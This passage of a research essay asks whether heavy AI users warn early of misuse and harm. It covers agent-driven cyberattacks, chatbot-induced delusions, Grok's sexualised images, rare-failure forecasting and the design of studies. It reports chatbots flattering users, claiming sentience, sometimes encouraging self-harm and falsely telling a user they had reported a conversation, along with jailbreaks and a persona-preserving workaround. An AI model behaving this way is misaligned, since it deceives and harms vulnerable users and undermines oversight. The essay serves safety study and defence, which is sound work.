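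In February, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a series of reports by the company's threat researchers, described attackers' gains in late 2025 as improvements in productivity. By May, Google had found a suspected Chinese state-linked group using publicly available agent tools against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian security platform. It had also found criminals preparing a mass attack with a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, though probably not Google's Gemini. Even so, it reported that attackers most often used models for research and solving technical problems, as ordinary people do.

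Cybersecurity Dive, citing Google's research, reports that a range of state-linked and criminal groups had built AI into their attacks by September. SecurityBrief Asia describes one case in which attackers planned, built and ran a campaign to steal credentials in less than six hours. But it also reports Google's view that advanced attackers were only starting to use agents. That view is more cautious than Anthropic's account from the same month, perhaps partly because Anthropic had selected its most notable cases.

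In November 2026, Google announced what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the attackers' tools gained speed but lost stealth, leaving conspicuous traces. A year earlier, Anthropic had said that the model's tendency to invent results still stood in the way of full automation. The state campaign had correctly suggested that attacks would become more automated, but not how long they would still require human approvals.

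Anthropic notes that Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method of theft that the suspected Russian state group had used. The report supports Anthropic's account of the method but doesn't confirm how much of the work AI did. Google's evidence is more useful on that point because it comes from Google's own investigations and concerns other models as well as Claude.

### Whether publication helped the method spread

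Anthropic's first report may have helped its own prediction come true. It described the campaign phase by phase, including which jobs the agent did and when people stepped in. Anthropic did not publish the group's code, but a competent programmer could learn from the report that such a system worked and roughly how to organise one, which can save a great deal of trial and error.

Free software probably played a larger part in some of the later cases. The activist and the criminal from the booking-site attacks both used publicly available agent frameworks. Anthropic says that such frameworks give anyone who downloads them much of the same scaffolding, and that several of the operations it investigated ran on them or on modified versions. These attackers did not need to read about the state group, although the people who wrote the frameworks might have read about it. The release date of each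 version could help settle whether they did, because a design published before November 2025 cannot have come from Anthropic's report.

Other attackers may have arrived at the method independently as models improved. The extortionist of summer 2025 had worked out much of it before either report appeared. Anyone with a programming agent that can work for hours might think to give it security tools and a target, just as ordinary users thought to use Claude Code for their taxes.

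The design of a useful warning system depends on what causes the spread. If attackers mostly download their scaffolds, anyone can get an early signal by tracking how many people adopt each framework, without needing a provider's logs. If they learn from published reports, a company can give defenders a head start by telling them before it publishes. Anthropic did this to some extent in 2025, when it notified affected organisations and authorities within ten days of detecting the campaign, well before publishing.

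If attackers mostly worked the method out for themselves, the state group was only the first that Anthropic caught using it on such a scale, and others would have used it at about the same time without the group's example. In that case, Anthropic could have got the same warning, perhaps earlier, by building a similar scaffold and trying it on a test network.

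## Harms that heavy or ordinary use reveals and technical skill does not

Some people come to harm while using a model much as its developer intended, unlike attackers and jailbreakers, who set out to break the provider's rules. Some of those harmed are delighted with the model. A panel of skilled users could easily miss such harms because its members have little reason to talk to a chatbot for hours about their private lives, and a panel is too small to encounter very rare failures.

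### Emotional dependence

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, defined power users by volume alone. Anyone who ranked among a day's 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, in which people talk to the model aloud, joined the group and stayed in it. Software then searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence and affection. It found these signs more often among the heavy users than in a random sample of voice mode users, and a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share.

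In a survey with 4,076 replies, however, heavy users answered much as the random sample did, and only a minority of either group thought of ChatGPT as a friend. It is sensible to look for dependent users among the heaviest accounts, but most people with those accounts are probably not dependent.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a related trial that asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it finished lonelier, socialised less and showed more dependence, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topics, not the time spent, so people who were becoming lonelier may have talked for longer. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the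 trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for six hours a day.

Because everyone in the trial used a chatbot, changes in loneliness during the trial may have had nothing to do with ChatGPT, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a study that did have a control group and found no overall effect of chatbot use on loneliness or relationships.

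Daily hours of use may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or, in the control group, one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the control group by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The effect was larger for people who had used ChatGPT for more months or years, but not for those who used AI for more time each day. Most participants used it mainly for practical tasks, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues for help.

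Participants knew which group they were in, so their expectations may explain some of the difference. If the result is right, though, a mild harm is spread across ordinary users who are unaware of it, and the most skilled and heaviest users would not stand out.

People's motives for using a chatbot may predict problematic use better than how often they use it. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) followed 114 adults for a year. People with stronger motives of any kind for using AI later reported more problematic use, meaning use that they struggled to control and that interfered with their lives. Using AI to manage feelings accounted for more of this link than frequency of use did, even for people whose original motives were practical.

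The result may look stronger than it is. The scale for problematic use was designed partly to measure whether people turn to AI to relieve anxiety, so it overlaps with the emotional use that is supposed to explain it. The follow-up survey also measured both at the same time. Still, a provider that sorts conversations by topic could easily test that explanation by comparing heavy emotional users with equally heavy users who mostly write code.

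### Delusions in long conversations

Some people have come to believe, over thousands of messages, that a chatbot is conscious or that they have made a great discovery with its help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studies the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. About half of the 19 had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as theories about travelling faster than light.

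A model labelled the messages and the researchers checked a sample of the labels. The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70 per cent of their messages and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21 per cent. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56 per cent of these cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 10 per cent.

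Moore and colleagues studied chat logs only from people who had been harmed, so the logs can't show how many equally heavy users come to no harm. The logs also can't show whether long conversations caused the delusions or the delusions led people to talk longer.

One user wanted the chatbot to keep its personality despite the safeguards, which is close to what a jailbreaker wants. Without needing any technical skill, the user asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve that personality, then pasted the message into new conversations.

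Testers cannot reproduce a months-long conversation in a short session, but they can continue one from another person's chat history. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses this method with 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions. It found that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of these conversations.

### Who noticed first

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that OpenAI staff saw the danger as early as 2020, when the company supplied the model behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their companions, and some wrote on public forums that they needed them to cope with depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance on eating disorders and suicide. OpenAI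 and Replika eventually parted ways.

Replika's users fit von Hippel's definition of lead users well. They had a strong need for company, and they used AI to meet it about five years before OpenAI faced similar attachments among ChatGPT's users. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, more than a third of UK citizens have now used AI for emotional support or social interaction. Anyone following Replika's forums would have had years of warning about these attachments, but a search for skilled users would not have led to them.

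Clinicians also raised concerns early. The Decoder reports that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in 2023 that chatbots could trigger delusions in vulnerable people.

The first sign of the 2025 cases came that March, when Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of emails from users who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not for distress, so the company did not see how common such conversations were.

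In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company released it even though some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off." Users immediately complained of absurd flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It is unclear how well the expert testers had understood the problem. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the testers had set up a channel to discuss it.

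This episode is good evidence for listening to skilled testers, who were right when the average user's rating was wrong. But the rollback did not solve the problem, because OpenAI returned to its late-March version, which Altman's comments implied was also too flattering. The experts and the most vocal users had objected to flattery that annoyed them, whereas the people in most danger enjoyed it and sent emails that read like praise. OpenAI also treated the rate at which users returned as an important measure of success, so someone who came back every day because of a delusion counted in its favor.

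Journalists and lawyers revealed the most serious cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before he killed himself, sued OpenAI. Moore and colleagues list seven more lawsuits that November, alleging addiction, delusions and suicide. They also cite a December letter from 42 state attorneys general demanding safeguards from chatbot developers, and a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed.

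Even a user who asks for help inside the product may not reach the developer. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the full conversations between ChatGPT and a user named Brooks. ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI made a less flattering model, GPT-5, the default in August 2025 and updated it that October with the help of more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models. Long conversations remain harder to handle, and OpenAI said in a later post that recognising risks that become clear only over time is a long-term challenge.

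OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of users in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million users, that would be 560,000 people. Yet a trial with 10,000 ordinary users would include about seven of them, too few to change an average rating. A random panel of 100 would have about a 7 per cent chance of including at least one.

Psychosis also occurs without chatbots, so the estimate is not a count of people harmed by them. OpenAI acknowledges that the estimate is also fragile. If the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,400 unaffected users, those errors alone would produce a figure of about 0.07 per cent of users.

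### Sexualised fake images

People who watched hobbyist communities could see by mid-2019 that some users would make sexualised fake images with image models, more than six years before the mass cases of early 2026. In late 2017, a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses swapped in. Within months, somebody had packaged the method as a free desktop program. In June 2019, an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, which turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, and withdrew it days later after a public outcry.

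Making a deepfake video in 2018 took a powerful graphics card, many pictures of the victim and hours of processing. xAI later added an editing feature to Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. According to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says*, users could alter a picture of a real person by typing requests such as "put her in a bikini". The photograph was often already on X, and Grok posted the result there too. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41 per cent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

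The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, produced a higher estimate. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group used AI to examine 20,000 images and classed 12,995 (65 per cent) as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images from an 11-day period gives about 3 million, or 190 a minute. With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 1 per cent, so the greater uncertainty is about what the software counted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the group did not look at the prompts, so its estimate includes both altered photographs of real people and images that Grok generated from text alone.

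On 9 January, xAI limited image editing to paying users, and five days later X restricted edits that undress real people. By then Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations.

The hobbyists were in principle a good warning, because they started early, their forums were easy to find and the practice spread. A tester could also have found the problem in a minute by typing the obvious request. xAI released the feature anyway, so the warning did no good. The hobbyists could not have shown when the images would become common or how many there would be, because both depended on a company making them easy to produce.

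### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

Some failures require only a very large number of queries. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance per query should occur about 1,000 times in a billion queries, but a small test will almost certainly miss it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to estimate this risk, even when the behaviour never appears in the test.

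The method relies on a model's ability to answer the same query differently each time. The elicitation probability of a query, *p*, is the chance that a response shows the behaviour in question. Researchers can estimate *p* by sending the same query many times. If they are looking for one exact wording, they can calculate *p* from the probabilities that the model gives to each word. Even if a thousand queries all seem safe, researchers can then measure how close each one came to failing.

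Most of the risk often comes from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, *p*. Let *Q*(*n*) be the value of *p* that only one query in *n* reaches, which is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* queries. *Q*(*n*) rises with *n* because a larger set of queries is more likely to include rare ones with high *p*.

To predict how fast it rises, Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The researchers assume the pattern called Gumbel and first convert each probability to a score:

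ψ = −log(−log *p*)

A higher *p* gives a higher score. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores under the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of this share falls in nearly a straight line:

log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative

One query in *n* scores above the level we want, so *S* = 1/*n* and log *S* = −log *n*. Solving for the score gives

ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

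(The paper has a minus sign before *b* here, apparently by mistake.) Converting the score back to a probability gives a power law:

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*), where *k* = −1/*a* and *C* = e^(*b*/*a*)

The researchers fit the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger values of *n*. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, and the researchers assume it will keep shrinking by that factor with each further tenfold increase.

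| Number of queries | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer that saw no failures in 1,000 queries would learn from this that, among a million queries, at least one probably produces a failure about once in every 15 tries.

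The same curve helps to forecast the chance of at least one failure when people send each query once. That chance is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where *pᵢ* is the chance that query *i* produces a failure. It can be high even when each query carries little risk. For example, a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one.

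Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest probability that any single query in a set of up to 90,000 would elicit the information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

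In a smaller and more realistic test, any answer containing a key fact counted as a failure. The researchers correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether at least one query would produce such an answer on more than half of its tries.

These results are impressive for such small samples, but real services handle billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as Jones and colleagues tested. They consider this only slightly more extrapolation, which seems optimistic. If the factor in the example were 0.8 instead of two thirds, the forecast for a billion queries would fall from 45 per cent to 9 per cent, and a line fitted to ten points could easily be that far off.

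### What volume forecasts and skilled users each find

A volume forecast assumes that later queries will resemble those in the test. Skilled users break this assumption when they invent a new kind of jailbreak or connect the model to new tools. Jones and colleagues did not study such changes, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt. The researchers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so they could not have forecast that a model would identify anonymous authors until somebody had thought to look for it.

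Skilled users have the opposite weakness. Jones and colleagues point out that people who search directly for failures can find examples too rare to occur in practice, and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

The two approaches overlap when many crude attempts can achieve the same thing as a few clever ones. The paper tests this trade-off with models in place of people. A tester with a fixed budget could buy queries from a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 10 to 100 times as many from a weaker one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case the researchers correctly forecast that ten times as many queries from the weaker model would find a more effective attack. Across 223 comparisons, they picked the better option 63 per cent of the time, while always making the more common choice would have been right 54 per cent of the time. When the options differed greatly, they were right 79 per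 cent of the time.

In that experiment, both models had the same target answers. It is still unknown how much the failures that skilled people find overlap with those that a large volume of use would reveal. For delusions the overlap is probably small, because neither a clever prompt nor a million separate short queries recreates a conversation that has gone on for months. A developer could, however, apply the forecasting method to the histories in *DelusionEval* by sampling many replies to each one and measuring how often the model encourages the delusion. The forecast would then estimate how bad the worst replies would become if many more people had conversations like those of these heavy users.

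## How to run and score a study of power users

To test without hindsight whether power users give early warning, researchers would collect dated predictions and state beforehand what counts as failure. For example, they might agree to abandon the approach if power users' predictions came true no more often than those of ordinary users.

### Who takes part and what they predict

The researchers would recruit lead users, people who are ahead of a named trend, through referrals or by searching logs and public posts. They would also need a random sample of ordinary users of the same models, and experts in fields where misuse is likely, such as fraud investigators. If the lead users predict no better than the random sample, being ahead of a trend doesn't help people predict. If they predict better than the random sample but no better than the experts, a developer could consult the experts instead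 of searching for lead users.

Adding lead users to an existing panel may be cheaper than starting a new one. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). Monthly surveys would also show when each group first mentioned a practice.

Researchers could also add an AI model as a competitor at little expense, giving it a batch of public posts about AI and asking it for the same number of predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several models are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. If the lead users couldn't beat the model, they would hardly be worth the effort of finding.

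Each prediction needs a practice, a measure, a threshold and a deadline. "More people will trust agents with money" is useless because almost anything would confirm it. A better prediction is that by 1 December 2027, at least 5 per cent of adults in a particular national survey will have let an agent negotiate a bill for them, compared with under 1 per cent today. For misuse, the threshold might be that four of ten named retailers find agent-written claims in a random sample of their refund claims. The retailers would have to check their samples the same way at the start and end, because better detection could otherwise be mistaken for growth in misuse.

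Researchers could check every prediction after three, six, twelve and eighteen months instead of setting a single deadline, because practices spread at different speeds. In 2023, jailbreaks took an average of 23 days to move from forums to prompt websites, while solving problems in steps took more than two years to become a standard part of training. Much longer periods would leave few predictions to score. In a 2022 tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, only 38 of 172 questions had known outcomes about three years later.

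The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on those 38 questions, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress. Comparing groups can't reveal an error they all share, so researchers should also check whether developments generally came sooner or later than predicted.

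The judges should not know which group made a prediction. The predictions will need some editing to hide this, because a programmer who writes about "subagent orchestration" is easy to tell from a random member of the public. Calculating recall also requires a list of everything that spread during the period. Someone who has not seen the predictions should compile it, because a person who had read them would tend to notice the developments they mention.

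Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed similar rules in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. They registered their main outcome in advance, had assessors judge the tasks blind, and published the result even though it showed no significant difference. A study of lead users should also commit to publishing its results whatever they show, and should list every prediction that failed.

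### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

The trial also led to a forecasting study that comes close to this design. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict, before anyone knew the results, what share of novices would complete three core tasks in reconstructing a virus.

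| | With the internet only | With AI models as well |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew the work best made the worst forecasts, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Perhaps these people had forgotten how hard the work was to learn. Skilled AI users could similarly overestimate how easily other people will copy them. Parry and colleagues didn't select anyone for skill with AI, so their study shows that the method is practical but didn't test the claim about lead users.

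Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered a second survey after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a large disease outbreak had moved much closer together. Such convergence would spoil a comparison between groups, so each person should submit predictions before seeing anyone else's.

### A worked example

Suppose a panel of lead users and a comparison group of ordinary users each make 40 predictions, and 20 developments spread during the period. Twelve of the lead users' predictions and six of the ordinary users' come true, each about a different development.

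| | Lead users | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 40 | 40 |
| Came true | 12 | 6 |
| Precision | 30% | 15% |
| Recall | 60% | 30% |
| Came true with more than four months' warning | 7 | 5 |
| Precision, counting only those | 18% | 13% |
| Recall, counting only those | 35% | 25% |

A precision of 30 per cent means little by itself. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are like whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so we can only judge forecasters against one another. With a lower threshold for "spread", both groups might have got six more predictions right, raising their scores to 45 and 30 per cent, but the gap would still be 15 percentage points. If the ordinary users had matched the lead users' 12 correct predictions, the lead users' score would be no reason to look for lead users.

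Even this gap could be luck. If the two groups were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 18 per cent of the time. Each group would have to make about 120 predictions for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 30 and 15 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number needed is probably higher, because predictions do not succeed or fail independently, and one popular new product could make ten of them come true at once.

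The overlap between the two groups' predictions also matters. If the lead users predicted all six of the developments that the ordinary users did, a developer could stop asking the ordinary users. If there was no overlap, the two groups together predicted 18 of the 20 developments, and the developer should keep both.

In a second round, researchers could ask every participant to give a probability for each prediction on the combined list, without revealing who proposed it. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the development spread and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For a development that spread, a forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 and a forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49. This round measures how well participants judge whether a practice will spread, separately from how well they notice new practices.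 Lead users might be very good at noticing them but no better than anyone else at predicting which will spread. In that case, a developer should collect their observations and have someone else make the forecasts.

### Warnings that arrive in time

The last three rows of the table assume that the developer needs four months to build and test a safeguard. If we count only the warnings that left enough time, the lead users' advantage over ordinary users shrinks from six developments to two, because much of what the lead users saw was about to reach everyone.

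Four months is plausible. METR (2026), drawing lessons from the laboratory trial, estimates that teams of engineers took months to develop recent classifiers for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR recommends building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. A developer that had already built and tested a safeguard might need only two weeks to deploy it, and could then use nearly all of the lead users' 12 correct warnings.

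Researchers also have to decide whether to show the developer their predictions. If the developer acts on a warning, the prediction will look false, but withholding the warning to protect the study's results may let people come to harm. A reasonable compromise is to share serious predictions immediately and score them by how many people tried the practice, including those the developer stopped. Researchers should report these scores separately because the count of attempts depends on the developer's own monitoring.

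### Why users reveal or hide what they find

Many inventors give their ideas away. Kaulartz and von Hippel report that 91 per cent of consumers who innovate say money was not their motive. They needed the product, enjoyed making it or wanted to help others. Von Hippel calls publishing such work without asking for payment "free revealing". It takes less generosity than the term suggests. For example, a parent who invents something for a diabetic child loses nothing when another family copies it, and would have to make an effort to keep it secret. Businesses that innovate for their own use share less openly because they profit from keeping the innovation to themselves.

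The 91 per cent figure comes from consumer products, and it would probably be lower for many uses of AI. Someone who has found a good way to plan meals with a model loses nothing by sharing the prompt. A freelancer who uses an agent to do a week's work in a day may have to lower their prices if clients find out. A fraudster's method stops working once shops know about it. Free revealing is therefore likely to be rarest for the practices that matter most to a study of misuse.

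Employees also have reasons to hide their use of AI. In a One Useful Thing post written when many companies had banned ChatGPT, Mollick described workers who secretly used it on their phones. Some feared punishment for breaking the ban, and others knew that people judge writing differently when they know AI produced it. Workers also worried that if they showed how to automate 90 per cent of a job, the company would dismiss 90 per cent of the people doing it. In his Twitter poll, which he called unscientific, more than half of the generative AI users said they had sometimes used it without telling anyone.

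Mollick suggests that employers promise not to lay anyone off because of AI and offer large rewards for good discoveries, such as a year's salary. A researcher can't make promises for an employer, but can keep participants' answers from the employer. One of his readers suggested a cheaper option, paying for any AI tool an employee wanted in return for a monthly paragraph on how they used it. A panel study could offer participants the same deal, and the dated paragraphs would show when each practice first appeared.

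People who test a model's limits may lose their accounts. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, says in a policy brief that AI companies often block safety research by imposing restrictive terms of service or suspending researchers who report flaws. A talk on the same proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, adds that researchers may fear hurting their chances of being hired by those companies. This would affect skilled users more than others, since the companies might hire them.

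### Access, rewards and legal protection

Developers have several ways to make disclosure safer or more profitable. Most of them work best for problems that the developer has already named.

OpenAI's biology bounties are a good way to test a particular safeguard, but a participant who discovers an unrelated danger has no claim to the prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer five set questions. In July, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the scheme a continuing private programme whose members must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The announcement does not give the number of successful jailbreaks so far. The new reward is ten times the highest reported asking price for a jailbroken chatbot, although a seller can sell the same chatbot many times.

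OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty suits unexpected findings better. *OpenAI Launches Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting AI Agent Vulnerabilities* (Pinkston, 2026) reports that the program accepts evidence of meaningful abuse and safety risks even if they are not conventional security flaws. A study of lead users could count how many submissions concerned something the company had not thought to test.

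Early access lets outsiders study a model before its public release. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited researchers to apply by January 2025 to study the company's next models. It asked for new tests and for controlled demonstrations of serious harm, preferably ones that widely used models could not produce. This gives researchers more room to find something unexpected than a fixed set of questions would. But the developer chooses who gets access, and in *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) say researchers should find out whether non-disclosure agreements deter testers from speaking publicly when a company misrepresents their results. Researchers who promise to publish their misses would have to settle that question before anyone signed an agreement.

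Competitions can help find lead users as well as reward them. Spann, Ernst and colleagues, in *Using experimental stock markets to identify innovative users*, found virtual stock markets effective for identifying lead users of consumer goods. Traders in these markets buy and sell shares whose final value depends on future events, so those who profit repeatedly have shown some foresight. But a market in misuse would be dangerous, because someone who stands to win money if a jailbreak reaches 10,000 people can post it to help that happen. Prizes for warnings about misuse should depend on the evidence submitted, not on whether the harm spreads.

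Developers can easily offer researchers legal protection. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, introduced a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research. An organisation that adopts such a statement authorises good-faith research and promises not to take legal action over it (HackerOne, 2026). It may still be able to close a researcher's account, so Goldstein and Sastry mention proposals for protection against both lawsuits and account closures. Neither protection would bring criminals forward, since fraud is not good-faith research. A panel that relies on these protections will learn what careful testers can do but will have to infer what criminals are doing.

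### Consent, privacy and harmful findings

Participants should know what the researchers will record, who will see it and when confidentiality ends, for instance if someone describes a planned attack. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives a simple example to follow. Its interviewers explained the study's goals and how they would protect anonymity, and obtained consent before asking any questions. The paper identifies participants only by type of employer and job, for example as a research scientist at a frontier AI company.

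Anonymity is harder to protect for lead users because an unusual invention can identify its inventor. Researchers also have to link each person's answers over months. They could label the answers with a code, store the names separately, and describe practices in general terms until several people had adopted them. A panel member's consent does not cover clients or relatives who appear in that member's conversations with a model, so asking members for their own descriptions is safer than asking for complete logs.

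Publishing a prediction about misuse can help people carry it out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that government AI safety institutes keep registers of planned studies and let only approved people read them. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly advises developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse. A study could publish the category, date and threshold of each dangerous prediction, and keep the method of misuse in the restricted register. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the prediction's full text, so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

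Being studied can change how panel members behave. Members who know that the researchers want surprises every month will look for them, which may produce more discoveries but makes the members less like other lead users. Some will stop doing anything embarrassing, or do it from another account. With permission, a provider could compare members' use before and after they joined with overall figures for similar users outside the panel. A well-known member may also make a prediction come true by telling 100,000 followers about it. The judges could check whether the predicted practice had spread among people who did not follow that member.

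### Controlled studies of uplift

A study of lead users can show that a practice is spreading, but it cannot easily show how much the model contributed. Controlled studies measure this directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without a model and comparing the results. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the average performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so a ratio of 1 means no uplift and 5 means a fivefold improvement. They also recommend testing the model alone to see whether the person adds anything. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody does with it, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

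Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial on laboratory biology, in which 153 novices worked for eight weeks without human guidance. All could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety classifiers. Only nine people completed the three core tasks, four of them with AI. But those with AI got further through the steps of most tasks.

With so few successes, Hong and colleagues' trial could have ruled out only a large effect. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would cause concern, such as a fivefold increase. The trial was big enough to detect a fivefold increase that reliably, but it would have missed a doubling more than half the time. Many earlier trials were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026),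 which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, compares trials including one with 8 participants and one with 30.

Results also depend heavily on the task. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate as those without. Participants knew whether they had AI, so their expectations may have affected their effort. But much of the contrast with the laboratory trial is probably real, because a model can answer a written question far more easily than it can help someone carry out a physical procedure.

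*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) tested 157 people on computer hacking between September 2025 and January 2026. AI raised the completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants, but most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. During part of the same period, Anthropic was catching real attackers whose agents did much of their hacking. These findings do not contradict each other, because the trial measured average results on set challenges, while the real attackers chose their own tools and targets, and Anthropic reported only the most notable cases.

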